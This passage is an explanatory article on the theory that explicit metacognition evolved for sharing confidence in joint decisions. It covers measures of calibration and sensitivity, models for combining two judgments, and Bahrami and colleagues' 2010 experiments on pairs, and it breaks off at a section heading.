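# Did explicit metacognition evolve for sharing confidence and coordinating group decisions?

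## What are metacognition and confidence, and what needs explaining?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student uses it to decide which lecture to review, and a witness uses it to judge how sure he is of the face he saw. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, credit the concept to the psychologist John Flavell, who in 1979 described it as knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena. Researchers in education and organisational psychology took up the concept first. Neuroscientists later concentrated on confidence, the sense of how likely one is to be right.

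Much self-monitoring happens without language. Monkeys, rats and pigeons will skip a difficult trial in conditions where a person would feel unsure. Humans adjust to their own uncertainty in the same way, but they can also consciously think "I'm sure" or "I doubt it" and say it aloud. In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) call it a pressing puzzle what purpose this conscious, reportable kind serves when automatic self-monitoring is so widespread. They propose that it exists to coordinate people, because stating confidence lets others decide how much weight to give a judgment. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as metacognition and how researchers measure it.

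### Implicit and explicit metacognition

Shea and colleagues define metacognition as control that uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process, such as its reliability. This is narrower than "thinking about thinking", which could cover almost any mental process that regulates another. In their example, someone perceives the length of a line. The average firing rate of a group of neurons in the visual cortex may represent the length, while the spread of firing rates across the group carries information about how far the neurons agree, and so about how reliable the estimate is. If the brain uses that spread to decide how much influence the estimate should have, it is engaging in metacognition. Someone who refuses cake because she is on a diet is also controlling herself, but she need not be using metacognition, because her goal can guide her without any representation of how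 well her mind is working.

This definition does not require consciousness. Implicit metacognition is automatic self-monitoring that makes little demand on working memory, the small store of information people keep ready for use. Explicit metacognition is conscious self-monitoring that is held in working memory and can be reported. (Shea and colleagues call these "system 1" and "system 2" metacognition.) A second task that fills working memory, such as remembering a string of digits, should therefore disrupt explicit metacognition but have little effect on implicit metacognition. Implicit metacognition may still be conscious. For example, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, count a vague conscious feeling that a sentence reads easily as implicit if it arises automatically and does not use working memory.

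Heyes and colleagues illustrate the contrast with skilled typists. After hitting a wrong key, a typist makes the next keystroke slightly later than usual, which is implicit monitoring. She may also be able to report the error, which is explicit monitoring. Implicit monitoring can occur without explicit monitoring. Shea and colleagues cite work by Logan and Crump from 2010 in which typists slowed down after errors they did not know they had made.

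Typists may even correct errors without noticing. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, collected nearly 15,000 typing errors in two online studies. Participants heard a word of seven or eight letters, had 1.8 seconds to type it, and then answered whether they had made an error, including any they had corrected. In the first study, they used backspace in 900 responses and reported no error after 173 of them (19.2%). In the second, they had to type out "yes" or "no", which made it less likely that they would give the wrong answer by accident, and they reported no error after 394 of 3,817 responses with backspaces (10.3%). When asked directly about those 394 trials, participants still denied trying to correct anything in 61% of them.

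The repairs that participants denied making did not cluster in the middle of words. This is evidence against simple forgetting, because people usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best. A bigger problem is that participants in the second study also claimed corrections on 825 trials in which they never pressed backspace. Their reports were unreliable in both directions, and some of the denials were probably careless answers. Still, Pinet and Nozari claim only that unnoticed repairs can happen, so only some of the denials need to be genuine.

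A person can thus register an error, slow down, and perhaps fix it without making any judgment she could report. Explicit metacognition is slower and takes up limited working memory, so it should bring some benefit in return. It might help individuals on their own. People who know their memory is poor set reminders, and students who can tell what they have not understood use their study time better. It might also help people work together, by letting them tell others which judgments to rely on. Heyes and colleagues accept both uses. The dispute is over which of them, if either, explains why the capacity exists.

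### How researchers measure confidence

In research on joint decisions, confidence refers specifically to an estimate of the probability that one's own answer is correct. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) define it in *Optimally interacting minds* as an internal estimate, so experimenters must infer it from behaviour.

Most experiments on confidence ask participants for a rating after a decision. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) analysed data from participants who judged which of two brief displays contained a target. They moved a marker left for the first display or right for the second, by one to five steps, with more steps for more confidence. Ratings like these are easy to collect, but a "4" has no fixed meaning, so one person's 4 may express the same confidence as another's 2. Percentages are better in this respect, because an experimenter can compare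 "70%" with the share of answers given that rating that are correct.

Participants can also bet money on the decision they have just made. This gives them a reason to take care, but a cautious person may bet little on an answer she thinks is probably right.

Opt-out tasks don't require a confidence report. Instead, the participant may skip a trial for a smaller but certain reward. If a correct answer earns ten points, an error nothing and a skip seven, someone who wants the most points should skip whenever her confidence is below 70%. These tasks are attractive because animals can do them too. But an animal could learn to skip for a certain range of stimuli, just as it learns to respond "left" or "right" to others, without representing anything about its own judgment. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, therefore treat skipping by itself as first-order behaviour, a response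 to the stimulus.

They see more promise in measures taken after the choice, such as how long an animal will wait for its reward. An animal that waits longer when it has chosen correctly shows what they call "behaviour about behaviour". But Fleming and colleagues point out that the same evidence might drive both the choice and the wait, with no separate representation of how reliable the choice was. A verbal statement of confidence is a much better sign of explicit metacognition than a skip or a wait, although it too could be based only on how hard the stimulus looked.

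### Calibration, bias and metacognitive sensitivity

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. When a well-calibrated person says "75%", she is right three times out of four. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a person's correct answers from her errors. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, apply both terms to people and machines. They describe a common measure of sensitivity, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. This chance is 0.5 when confidence doesn't help tell the two apart and 1 when it separates them perfectly.

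Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. Ana reports 75% confidence every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but a listener can't tell from her reports which 25 answers to distrust. Ben reports 95% confidence on 60 questions and gets 57 right. On the other 40, he reports 45% confidence and gets 18 right. He is as well calibrated as Ana and has the same average confidence, but a listener can tell from his reports which 40 answers include most of his errors.

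Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe the opposite case: an imagined subject who gets 60% of the questions right and gives 90% confidence to every correct answer and 80% to every error. Her confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but her calibration is very poor.

| | Correct | Stated confidence | Average confidence | Metacognitive sensitivity |
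|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | always 75% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Ben | 75% | 95% or 45% | 75% | 0.82 |
| Fleming and Lau's subject | 60% | 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 86% | 1.00 |

The third person also has a strong metacognitive bias, which is a general tendency to report high or low confidence whatever the quality of one's answers. Her average confidence is 26 points above her accuracy. Some psychologists, including Fleming and Lau in places, also call this "calibration". But bias and calibration are worth distinguishing, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Someone who is right 60% of the time when she says "90%", and 80% of the time when she says "60%", could have hardly any bias on average and still be wrong about her chances at both levels.

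The Brier score puts calibration and the separation of answers into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an error as 0, so a lower score is better. Fleming and Lau give its decomposition:

Brier score = O + C − R

O equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers. C is the average squared gap between each stated level of confidence and the rate of correct answers at that level, and is zero when calibration is perfect. R, the resolution, is the average squared gap between those rates and *p*, so it grows as a person's confidence better separates correct answers from wrong ones. Ana's score is 0.1875 + 0 − 0 = 0.1875. Ben has the same O and C but an R of 0.06, so his score is 0.1275. Fleming and Lau's subject scores 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262, the worst of the three.

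That ranking holds for a listener who takes every percentage at face value. A listener who had learned that the third person says "90%" when she is right and "80%" when she is wrong would always know whether to believe her. A partner who knows someone's habits can correct for bias and poor calibration, but knowing Ana's habits doesn't help, because she says the same thing whether she is right or wrong.

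Sensitivity is harder to measure than the table suggests, because it depends on the difficulty of the task. Someone who guesses at random can't tell which answers are right, however good their self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend comparing the evidence that seems to inform a person's confidence with the evidence that informed the decision. They call the ratio of the first to the second metacognitive efficiency. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was not reflected in the confidence rating.

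Such corrections only partly work. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six existing data sets. All 17 fell when he deliberately corrupted a few of the confidence ratings, so they all pick up the link between confidence and accuracy. But many still varied strongly with task performance, and most had poor test-retest reliability, meaning that a person's score on one occasion did not predict their score on another well. Showing that one person is better at metacognition than another therefore takes much more data than a single session provides.

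### Noisy evidence and the psychometric curve

People need confidence judgments because their evidence is noisy. The experiments on pairs of people use a visual task in which the experimenter can measure that noise. In the version by Bahrami and colleagues, a participant sees two displays in succession, each showing six striped patches for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch (the target) has slightly higher contrast than the rest, and the participant must say which display contained it. *Learning to Make Collective Decisions* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2013) describes a later version in which the target's contrast varied randomly among four values, from very easy to very hard to detect.

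The experimenter then plots the participant's proportion of "second" answers against the contrast difference, which is the contrast at the target's location in the second display minus that in the first. The resulting psychometric curve rises from near zero, when the target was plainly in the first display, to near one, when it was plainly in the second. The curve is steep for an observer with sharp eyes, who switches from "first" to "second" over a narrow range of differences, and more gradual for one with poorer eyes.

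Bang and colleagues model each look at the displays as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. The true contrast difference, Δ*c*, is its centre, and its standard deviation, σ, is the observer's noise. The curve is then

P(Δ*c*) = H((Δ*c* + *b*) / σ)

where H is the cumulative normal function and *b* is any leaning towards one of the two answers (which has nothing to do with metacognitive bias). The slope of the curve at its steepest point is

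*s* = 1 / √(2πσ²)

and this slope *s* is the measure of perceptual sensitivity, or how finely an observer tells stimuli apart. Twice the noise means half the slope.

Suppose Dina has a noise of 2 contrast points and Emil a noise of 4, and neither is biased towards either answer. Dina's slope is about 0.20 and Emil's about 0.10. When the target is in the second display and stands out by 2 points, Dina answers "second" 84% of the time and Emil 69% of the time. These figures measure only how well they see the target. Emil might still be better than Dina at knowing when he is wrong, relative to the evidence he has.

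Perceptual noise also determines how confident each of them ought to be. Suppose both get the same internal reading on one trial, 3 points in favour of the second display. If all contrast differences were equally likely beforehand, Dina has a 93% chance of being right and Emil 77%. Each brain might well account for its own noise without any conscious judgment, and that could be enough for a person who decides alone. But when Dina says "first" and Emil says "second", neither can tell from the answer alone how strong or how noisy the other's reading was.

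## What is the claim that explicit metacognition exists for coordinating people?

Dina and Emil could settle their disagreement by telling each other how sure they are. In *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, Frith (2012) proposed that people have explicit metacognition largely because it makes exchanges like this possible. In 2014, Frith, Shea and four colleagues developed the proposal into an argument about which reliability signals each brain can use.

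### Frith's proposal

Frith starts from how badly people understand their own minds. In one experiment he describes, people chose between two jams. The experimenters then secretly handed some of them the jam they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. More than half the time, people missed the switch and justified a choice they had not made. In a typing study, Logan and Crump inserted false errors into the text on the screen. Many typists accepted the blame for them, although their fingers slowed only after real errors. Frith takes people's readiness to give such accounts, accurate or not, as a clue to what explicit metacognition is for.

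People can act together without explicit metacognition. In a study by Sebanz and colleagues, participants who pressed a button for only one colour responded equally fast whichever way the stimulus pointed. Once a partner sat beside them and responded to the other colour, they slowed down whenever the stimulus pointed away from their own button. They took account of the partner's task automatically, even though this made them slower. Frith thinks this automatic attunement, which he calls the "we-mode", already supports much joint action.

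Explicit metacognition lets people discuss their actions and perceptions. Discussing actions helps people share resources, because it lets them hold each other responsible. Frith cites an experiment in which players paid to punish others who had kept back money from a common pool, but didn't punish those who had only followed written instructions, although the loss was the same. Discussing perceptions helps people share information. Two people who compare what they saw can sometimes detect a faint signal better than either could alone. Frith concludes that "the major, if not the only, function" of explicit metacognition is to improve social interaction. He believes that it evolved because it improved joint decisions, that only humans have it, and that it appeared before language.

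Frith also argues that because people can't observe their own mental processes directly, others can easily change their beliefs about those processes. In experiments by Job and colleagues, people who had heard that effort uses up willpower persisted less after exerting themselves, while people who had heard that practice strengthens it persisted more. Frith suspects that discussion makes such beliefs more accurate over many generations, though he calls this an intuition.

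This argument has two problems. First, Frith defines metacognition as something that allows people to communicate their thoughts to others, which builds much of his conclusion into the definition. Second, the jam experiment is about people's reasons for a choice. Someone who is bad at knowing why she chose a jam can still be good at knowing whether she saw a faint target, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence is of little use to the person who has it.

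### From private signals to shared ones

Shea and colleagues define metacognition without mentioning communication. They first describe how automatic processes can manage the several systems that compete to control one person's behaviour. General learning processes use experience to determine which system is reliable in which circumstances. They can use any cue that predicts success, such as the spread of firing rates, the time a process takes, or the simultaneous activation of two incompatible responses. None of this requires working memory, so implicit metacognition seems to be enough for control within one person.

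The situation changes when two people share a task. Emil's learning processes have direct access to the reliability signals in his own brain but not to those in Dina's. This doesn't matter for some tasks, such as moving in time with each other, which they can do by following each other's limbs. But if they have to decide whose perception to trust, they will usually do better if each knows how reliable the other's is. Each must therefore pick out the relevant signals and pass them on. Shea and colleagues propose that this selection and broadcasting is the distinctive role of explicit metacognition. It allows what they call supra-personal cognitive control, the control of cognitive processes that lie in two or more people. For example, if Dina says she is certain and Emil says he is guessing, Dina's visual system can determine what both of them do.

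Selection matters because working memory is small. Shea and colleagues cite some evidence that people under mental load stop using several cues and rely on a single summary instead. Confidence could be such a summary, since one number can reflect both how strong a person's evidence is and how noisy it is. Nobody knows whether participants in the experiments on pairs could have reported strength and noise separately.

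On this account, explicit metacognition does three jobs:

- It makes reliability signals available for report, so that a weak reading can become "I'm not sure".
- It works out what a signal means for action. A group that hears "I'm not sure" might try harder, start again or give the speaker's opinion less weight.
- It infers how reliable a process is when the brain has no ready signal, by combining several weaker cues.

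Shea and colleagues suppose that people have fairly direct access to their confidence in what they see, but must infer how easy something will be to learn. A person may also treat a slow answer as doubtful because she has learned that she answers slowly when her evidence conflicts. Inference leaves more room for error, because she might be slow for some other reason, such as tiredness. Reports based on direct access should therefore match accuracy more closely than inferred ones.

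Other researchers have adopted the division between explicit metacognition for joint decisions and implicit metacognition for individual control, but the evidence for it from the brain is limited. In 2012 Frith knew of no attempt to separate the neural bases of the two kinds, and a later study, *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, describes the support from neuroimaging as partial.

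### Coordinating now and teaching for later

People can use explicit metacognition to coordinate while a task is under way, which Shea and colleagues call synchronic control. Doubles partners in tennis talk about confidence during a match, and mock jurors consider how confident a witness is when deciding whether to believe her.

They also describe a diachronic kind, in which one person changes how another will think in the future. Suppose someone is trying to name as many animals as possible and runs out of ideas. A teacher can tell him to go through subcategories such as farm animals and pets. The next time his memory fails, he can use the strategy without the teacher, perhaps in a task he does alone.

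People can also teach each other what a metacognitive feeling means. Heyes and colleagues give the example of children who take difficult multiple-choice tests of verbal comprehension. Their teachers tell them to reread any question that seems easy and whose answer seems obvious, because it may be a trap. The children learn to treat a feeling of ease as a warning. Shea and colleagues think that in this way groups develop theories of how to think, improve some through discussion and pass them on. This would contribute to cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge and skills over generations.

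Such teaching requires little insight into how the mind works. People are very wrong about the visual information they use to catch a ball, but they can still tell a teammate how sure they are of catching it. Teaching does require more than sharing confidence for a single decision, when Emil only needs to know how sure Dina is at that moment. To teach him what to do the next time he feels unsure, she has to describe the feeling and connect it to a strategy.

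### How strong is the claim?

Shea and colleagues distinguish several versions of their claim. The most modest is that explicit metacognition plays a part when people successfully coordinate on a task that depends on processes in more than one person. Researchers can test this version on people today, and it implies nothing about the distant past.

On the bolder version, the ability to represent reliability in working memory evolved because it allowed more sophisticated cooperation. Early humans might already have had working memory, deliberate reasoning and even language before they could bring reliability signals into that system. Shea and colleagues accept that controlling one's own behaviour is probably the most obvious use of explicit metacognition in everyday life, but on this version that use came second, as a side effect. A student who realises that she hasn't understood a page, for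 example, would be using an ability that evolved for working with others.

The most radical version of the claim is that the whole working-memory system behind slow, deliberate thought evolved to select and broadcast reliability signals. If so, planning and mental arithmetic would be by-products of sharing confidence. Shea and colleagues mention this possibility without defending it. They also leave open the possibility that other animals have working memory and selective attention but don't use them to process metacognitive information, which fits poorly with the radical version.

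They decline to speculate about how any of these steps relates to the emergence of consciousness. When they call a representation "conscious", they mean only that a person can use it directly for report, reasoning and memory. Frith goes further in a paper with Metzinger (2016), which argues that conscious experience is necessary for cumulative culture to emerge, partly because the experience of regret brings a group's norms into line with a person's own preferences. No version of the 2014 claim depends on that argument.

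Shea and colleagues call their evidence for the evolutionary versions of the claim limited, and they list predictions that could count against those versions. They also allow that the selection may have been genetic, cultural or both.

### Metacognition for the individual

The more traditional view is that metacognition helps people manage their own minds. Proust (2019), following the psychologists Nelson and Narens, defines metacognition by this role. Monitoring helps with study, memory and errors, and lets people notice that their attention has wandered. Poor monitoring also harms the individual. Heyes and colleagues cite evidence that people who are overconfident about their knowledge of information security are more likely to take risks online.

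Shea and colleagues can reply that implicit metacognition already handles much of this. The individual view therefore depends on finding tasks that one person does alone and that automatic monitoring can't manage. Fleming and colleagues suggest that metacognition may matter little for simple behaviours and more for reasoning and planning. They also point out that it lets people represent what they don't know. Perception mostly represents what is there, and people don't notice the blind spot in their vision. Someone who recognises that they don't know something can try to find out.

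Another possible function of explicit metacognition is handling new information that conflicts with old habits. Dunstone and Caldwell (2018), in *Cumulative culture and explicit metacognition*, imagine a forager who sees someone else dig up plentiful tubers. To benefit, she may have to immediately change a way of searching that has often worked. They suggest that explicit metacognition helps her see that her habits no longer fit what she knows. She would need the same ability if she were alone and found tubers exposed by disturbed soil. Explicit metacognition could therefore be a general-purpose tool that is most useful in social settings because other people are a rich source of new information.

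In *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* (2019), Shea and Frith, two members of the 2014 team, make an even more direct case for private use. They discuss the global workspace, a form of working memory that makes information from separate systems available to many mental processes at once. In their example, a man sees a Hershey bar in a shop and remembers that his nephew likes candy but is allergic to nuts. He isn't sure the bar is free of nuts, and he is very sure he would regret making the boy ill, so he doesn't buy it. To decide, he has to weigh a perception, some memories and an expected emotion against one another. Shea and Frith argue that confidence provides a common scale for doing so. They write that the reason for sharing confidence between people "applies equally" within one person.

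This weakens an important premise of the 2014 argument. Automatic learning can determine how to weight a person's own signals if they have occurred together often enough. But the workspace can combine information that the person has never considered together, so there may be no past experience to learn from. In one experiment that Shea and Frith cite, people became worse at judging their own perceptual decisions when they also had to manipulate unrelated items in working memory, but not when they only had to keep the items in mind. Confidence judgments thus seem to depend on the same limited resource that people use for private reasoning. This is compatible with the modest version of the social claim, but it removes much of the reason to think that explicit metacognition has no important use for a person alone.

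Krupnik (2025), in *Metacognition serves allostasis and co-evolves with the social brain*, proposes that metacognition benefits the individual by helping to regulate the body. He presents it as a necessary step in the development of complex systems for doing so. He was responding to the idea that primates' social metacognition evolved as an adaptation to large groups, and he calls his view complementary to it. He also suggests that the self-directed and social forms of metacognition can occur separately.

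### Metacognition and other minds

A third view connects self-assessment with mindreading, the ability to work out what other people think, want and know. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, some researchers treat reportable metacognition as a full mindreading ability that people apply to themselves as well as to others. Fleming and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Fletcher and Carruthers, in which a system that evolved for social purposes also helps people monitor their own reasoning.

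Shea and colleagues use an example of two hunters and a rabbit to show how their view differs from the mindreading view. On a caricature of the mindreading view, metacognition lets one hunter infer that the other has seen the rabbit. On their own view, explicit metacognition lets a hunter tell the other that his own estimate of the rabbit's location is fairly reliable. This information is in the first instance about the speaker's own mind, and he has to communicate it.

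Frith had used a broader definition of metacognition in 2012, which included explicit reasoning about other people's beliefs. He argued that people need this reasoning to decide whether to cooperate at all. In his example game, two players each choose to hunt a stag or a rabbit. They get a large reward if both choose the stag, but a player who chooses it alone gets the worst outcome. Before choosing the stag, a player therefore needs to be confident that the other will choose it too, and not just sure where the stag is.

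Indirect evidence links explicit metacognition to mindreading, the ability to infer other people's mental states. According to *The future of metacognition research*, children begin to judge their own performance explicitly at four to five years old, about the age when they pass tests of mindreading. Some studies find that autistic people have difficulty with both abilities, though the results are mixed. In one experiment, people's confidence ratings became less accurate when they also had to think about someone else's mental states, but not when they did a different, equally demanding task.

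These results suggest that the two abilities share some mechanisms, but they don't show which use of those mechanisms came first. They are also consistent with explicit metacognition having a social origin unrelated to sharing confidence. If people first evolved to interpret others and later applied the same ability to themselves, being able to say "I'm not sure" could be a useful by-product of mindreading.

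### From usefulness to origin

Even if explicit metacognition is very useful for coordination today, it need not have evolved for that purpose. Heyes and colleagues describe how people learn to read by putting old brain mechanisms to a new use. Genetic evolution shaped those mechanisms for recognising small objects, so the value of reading doesn't show that they evolved for it. Similarly, sharing confidence could be the side effect, the reverse of what Shea and colleagues propose. People might first have used explicit confidence to reason and plan, and only later begun to tell each other about it.

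Even if explicit metacognition turned out to be unique to humans, that wouldn't show that it evolved for coordinating people. Humans cooperate far more than other primates, but they also plan further ahead, so uniqueness would fit either explanation. Frith prefers the social explanation, but mentions the possibility that human metacognition differs in having an extra level of control, which makes people more flexible in planning for the future and reacting to change.

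The order in which abilities appear in childhood might hint at what explicit metacognition is for. In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that explicit metacognition is primarily social and that private reflection comes later. An experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a box, and an adult partner who had to name the animal asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" Three-year-olds who couldn't see the animal admitted that they didn't know in 63% of trials. Another group had no partner, and the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked the question herself. Those children admitted that they didn't know in 45% of trials. When children in either group could see the animal, they almost never said they didn't know.

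Earlier studies without a partner had found rates of only 22% and 30%, so these children did surprisingly well in both versions. The difference between the two versions was not significant (*p* = 0.11), and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this control study didn't fully support their hypothesis. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the partner needed the answer while the experimenter already knew it, and children may respond better to a sincere question. An ability that appears first in conversation also need not have evolved for conversation.

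### From private signals to explicit ones

The other gap in the argument is that a shared signal may not need to be conscious. Emil can't use Dina's private reliability signals unless something makes them public, but her behaviour might do that without any explicit judgment. Heyes and colleagues note that people automatically convey confidence through posture, gestures, facial expression and voice, and that others automatically interpret these signals. Frith suggests that people may even read a partner's confidence more accurately than their own, because they can see how quickly and vigorously the partner acts.

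A honeybee swarm chooses a nest site by pooling information through waggle dances, and its choices can be better than those of individual bees. Frith presumes that the dance is automatic. He points out that bees can apply this skill only to a few fixed problems, such as finding a new home, while humans quickly invent ways to share what they know about new problems.

Automatic signals between people have limits too. People interpret others' movements by comparison with their own, so a fast mover and a slow mover can disagree about how confident someone is after seeing the same action. Dina could correct such a misunderstanding by explaining that she always moves slowly. Emil also can't learn from her hesitation alone why she is unsure or what to do when he feels the same way.

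The best reason to think that coordination requires explicit metacognition is therefore that explicit metacognition is flexible. It lets people handle new tasks, clear up misunderstandings and teach each other how to use their own minds. The ability to handle new tasks also makes it valuable to the lone shopper and the lone forager. Teaching is harder for the individual view to explain, because it always involves someone else. But pupils may later use what they learned when working alone, and Shea and colleagues count such solitary tasks among the possible benefits of teaching.

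## When do two people decide better than the better of the two?

If explicit metacognition helps people coordinate, pairs who share their confidence should make better decisions. A pair can beat its weaker member just by always following the better one, so the harder test is whether it can beat its better member. Bahrami and colleagues ran this test in 2010, and many later experiments copy their design.

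Both partners watched the same two displays, and each privately chose the one they thought contained the faint target. They then saw each other's choices. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked and settled on a joint answer. The computer then showed them which display was correct.

The joint answers produce a psychometric curve, just as one person's answers do. Its slope, *S*, measures the pair's perceptual sensitivity. Dividing *S* by the slope of the better member's curve gives the collective benefit. A value above 1 means that the pair was more sensitive than its better member.

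### Four ways to combine two judgments

Bahrami and colleagues compared four models of what partners learn from each other. Each model predicts *S* from the partners' own slopes, *s*₁ and *s*₂.

If partners share only their answers and don't know who is better, they might as well flip a coin when they disagree. The joint curve is then the average of their two curves, and *S* is the average of their slopes. If they also get feedback, they can learn who is right more often and always adopt that person's answer. *S* then equals the higher of the two slopes.

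In the weighted confidence sharing model, partners also convey their confidence on each trial as a single number, the strength of their evidence divided by its noise. In the direct signal sharing model, they convey the strength and the noise separately. Researchers also use this second model to describe how one brain combines sight and touch.

The predictions of the two sharing models follow from simple algebra. Suppose the true contrast difference is Δ*c*. As in the model of a single observer, the partners' readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, vary around Δ*c* with noise σ₁ and σ₂. A positive reading favours the second display. For simplicity, assume that the partners' errors are independent and that neither partner is biased towards one answer.

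Under weighted confidence sharing, the partners exchange *x*₁/σ₁ and *x*₂/σ₂, add them, and answer "second" if the sum is positive. A reading divided by its own noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the sum of two has a standard deviation of √2. Its average is Δ*c*/σ₁ + Δ*c*/σ₂. The chance that the pair answers "second" is therefore

P(Δ*c*) = H(Δ*c* (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂) / √2)

This is the curve of a single observer for whom 1/σ equals (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2. Slopes are proportional to 1/σ, so

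*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

Under direct signal sharing, the pair knows both readings and both noise levels. It can then give each reading a weight of 1/σ², which makes the combined estimate as accurate as possible. The pair answers "second" if *x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂² is positive. That sum has an average of Δ*c*(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and a variance of 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

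P(Δ*c*) = H(Δ*c* √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²))

and therefore

*S* = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

If Dina and Emil, whose noise is 2 and 4 contrast points, share confidence, they should perform like one observer with a noise of 1.89. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, a study of partners who communicate through touch, gives this joint noise as √2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂). If they share their readings and noise levels separately, their joint noise should fall to 1.79. Both figures are best cases that hold only if people judge their own evidence accurately and convey it without loss.

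When two people choose between two answers, adding up their confidence means adopting the answer of whoever is more confident. If they disagree, one number is positive and the other negative, so the sum takes the sign of the one larger in magnitude. A computer could apply this rule to people who never meet, and Bang and colleagues cite evidence that this can be enough to produce a gain.

### Why a weak partner can make the pair worse

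The models differ most when one partner sees much better than the other, as when the better partner has a slope of 1 and the weaker partner has a slope of 0.3 rather than 0.8.

| Model | Predicted slope of the pair | Partners with slopes 1 and 0.8 | Partners with slopes 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Following the better member | max(*s*₁, *s*₂) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
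| Weighted confidence sharing | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Direct signal sharing | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

When the weaker partner is 80% as sensitive as the better one, sharing confidence makes the pair 27% more sensitive than the better member alone. If the weaker partner is only 30% as sensitive, the pair does 8% worse than the better member alone, even though both partners report their confidence accurately.

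If *r* is the weaker partner's slope (a measure of sensitivity) divided by the better partner's, the collective benefit under weighted confidence sharing is (1 + *r*)/√2. This is greater than 1 only if *r* is greater than √2 − 1, so a pair does worse than its better member alone when the weaker partner is less than about 41% as sensitive. Under direct signal sharing, the benefit is √(1 + *r*²), which is always above 1 because a pair that knows how noisy a reading is can weight it accordingly.

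Confidence discounts the weaker partner's noisier readings, but not enough. It weights each reading by 1/σ, when the best weight is 1/σ². In the pair with slopes of 1 and 0.3, the weaker partner's reading gets 30% of the weight of the better partner's, when it should get 9%.

A single trial shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the better partner has a noise of 3 and a reading of +3, while the weaker has a noise of 10 and a reading of −12. If all contrast differences were equally likely beforehand, the better partner should be 84% sure that the target was in the second display, and the weaker 88% sure that it was in the first. The pair follows the weaker partner because he is more confident. But he could easily get a reading of −12 when the true difference is slightly positive, while his partner would be much less likely to get +3 if the true difference were anywhere near −12. Someone who knew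 both readings and both noise levels would be 73% sure that the target was in the second display.

### The four experiments of 2010

In their first experiment, Bahrami and colleagues tested 15 pairs of people with fairly similar eyesight. The weaker partner's slope was always more than half the better partner's. The pairs had significantly steeper slopes than their better partners (*p* < 0.001). This ruled out coin flipping and following the better partner, since neither can produce this gain. The results fitted both sharing models, which make almost the same prediction for similar partners.

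To separate those two models, the researchers needed partners who differed greatly. In the second experiment, with 11 pairs, they secretly added visual noise to one or both partners' displays on randomly chosen trials. Pairs again beat their better member when both partners got noise (*p* = 0.03) and when neither did (*p* = 0.007). When only one partner got noise, pairs showed no reliable gain and did significantly worse than direct signal sharing predicted. Most pairs whose similarity ratio fell below 0.4 did worse than their better member, as weighted confidence sharing predicts.

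Collective benefit also rose with similarity at about the predicted rate. If *r* is again the ratio of the partners' slopes, the model implies a collective benefit of 0.71 + 0.71*r*, and the line that best fitted the data was 0.74 + 0.60*r*. This agreement is impressive, but it rests on only 11 pairs, each of which contributed four data points. Collective benefit and *r* also both have the better member's measured slope as their denominator. If chance makes that slope look too steep, both ratios fall, which creates some correlation even where there is no real relationship. The added noise did create large real differences between partners, so measurement error probably explains only part of the trend.

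The third experiment tested whether partners need to communicate anything besides their answers. Fourteen pairs saw each other's choices and got feedback, but couldn't talk. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to make the final decision. These pairs did no better than their better member (*p* = 0.85) and fell well short of the prediction for confidence sharing (*p* < 0.0001). Knowing each other's track record apparently didn't make up for being unable to discuss each case. But banning conversation also prevented partners from encouraging each other or discussing what to look for, so this experiment alone doesn't show that sharing confidence produced the gain.

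In the fourth experiment, 11 pairs could talk but never learned whether they were right. They still beat their better member (*p* = 0.022), and their performance didn't differ significantly from the confidence-sharing prediction, though a test with so few pairs could have missed a moderate shortfall. The gain over the better member is more informative, because people often have to decide together without finding out whether they were right, as jurors do. They can't learn whom to trust from past results, but they can still use each other's confidence.

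Bahrami and colleagues conclude that partners exchange a single measure that combines the strength of their evidence with its reliability. They couldn't rule out that partners had exchanged the two separately and then combined them badly, but they consider this unlikely because they never observed a pair discussing contrast and reliability separately. Other mistakes, such as habitually giving both opinions about equal weight regardless of competence, could also hurt unequal pairs. The results match what partners would achieve by sharing confidence, but they don't establish that partners perform that calculation.

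### Sorkin's model and the problem of unequal partners

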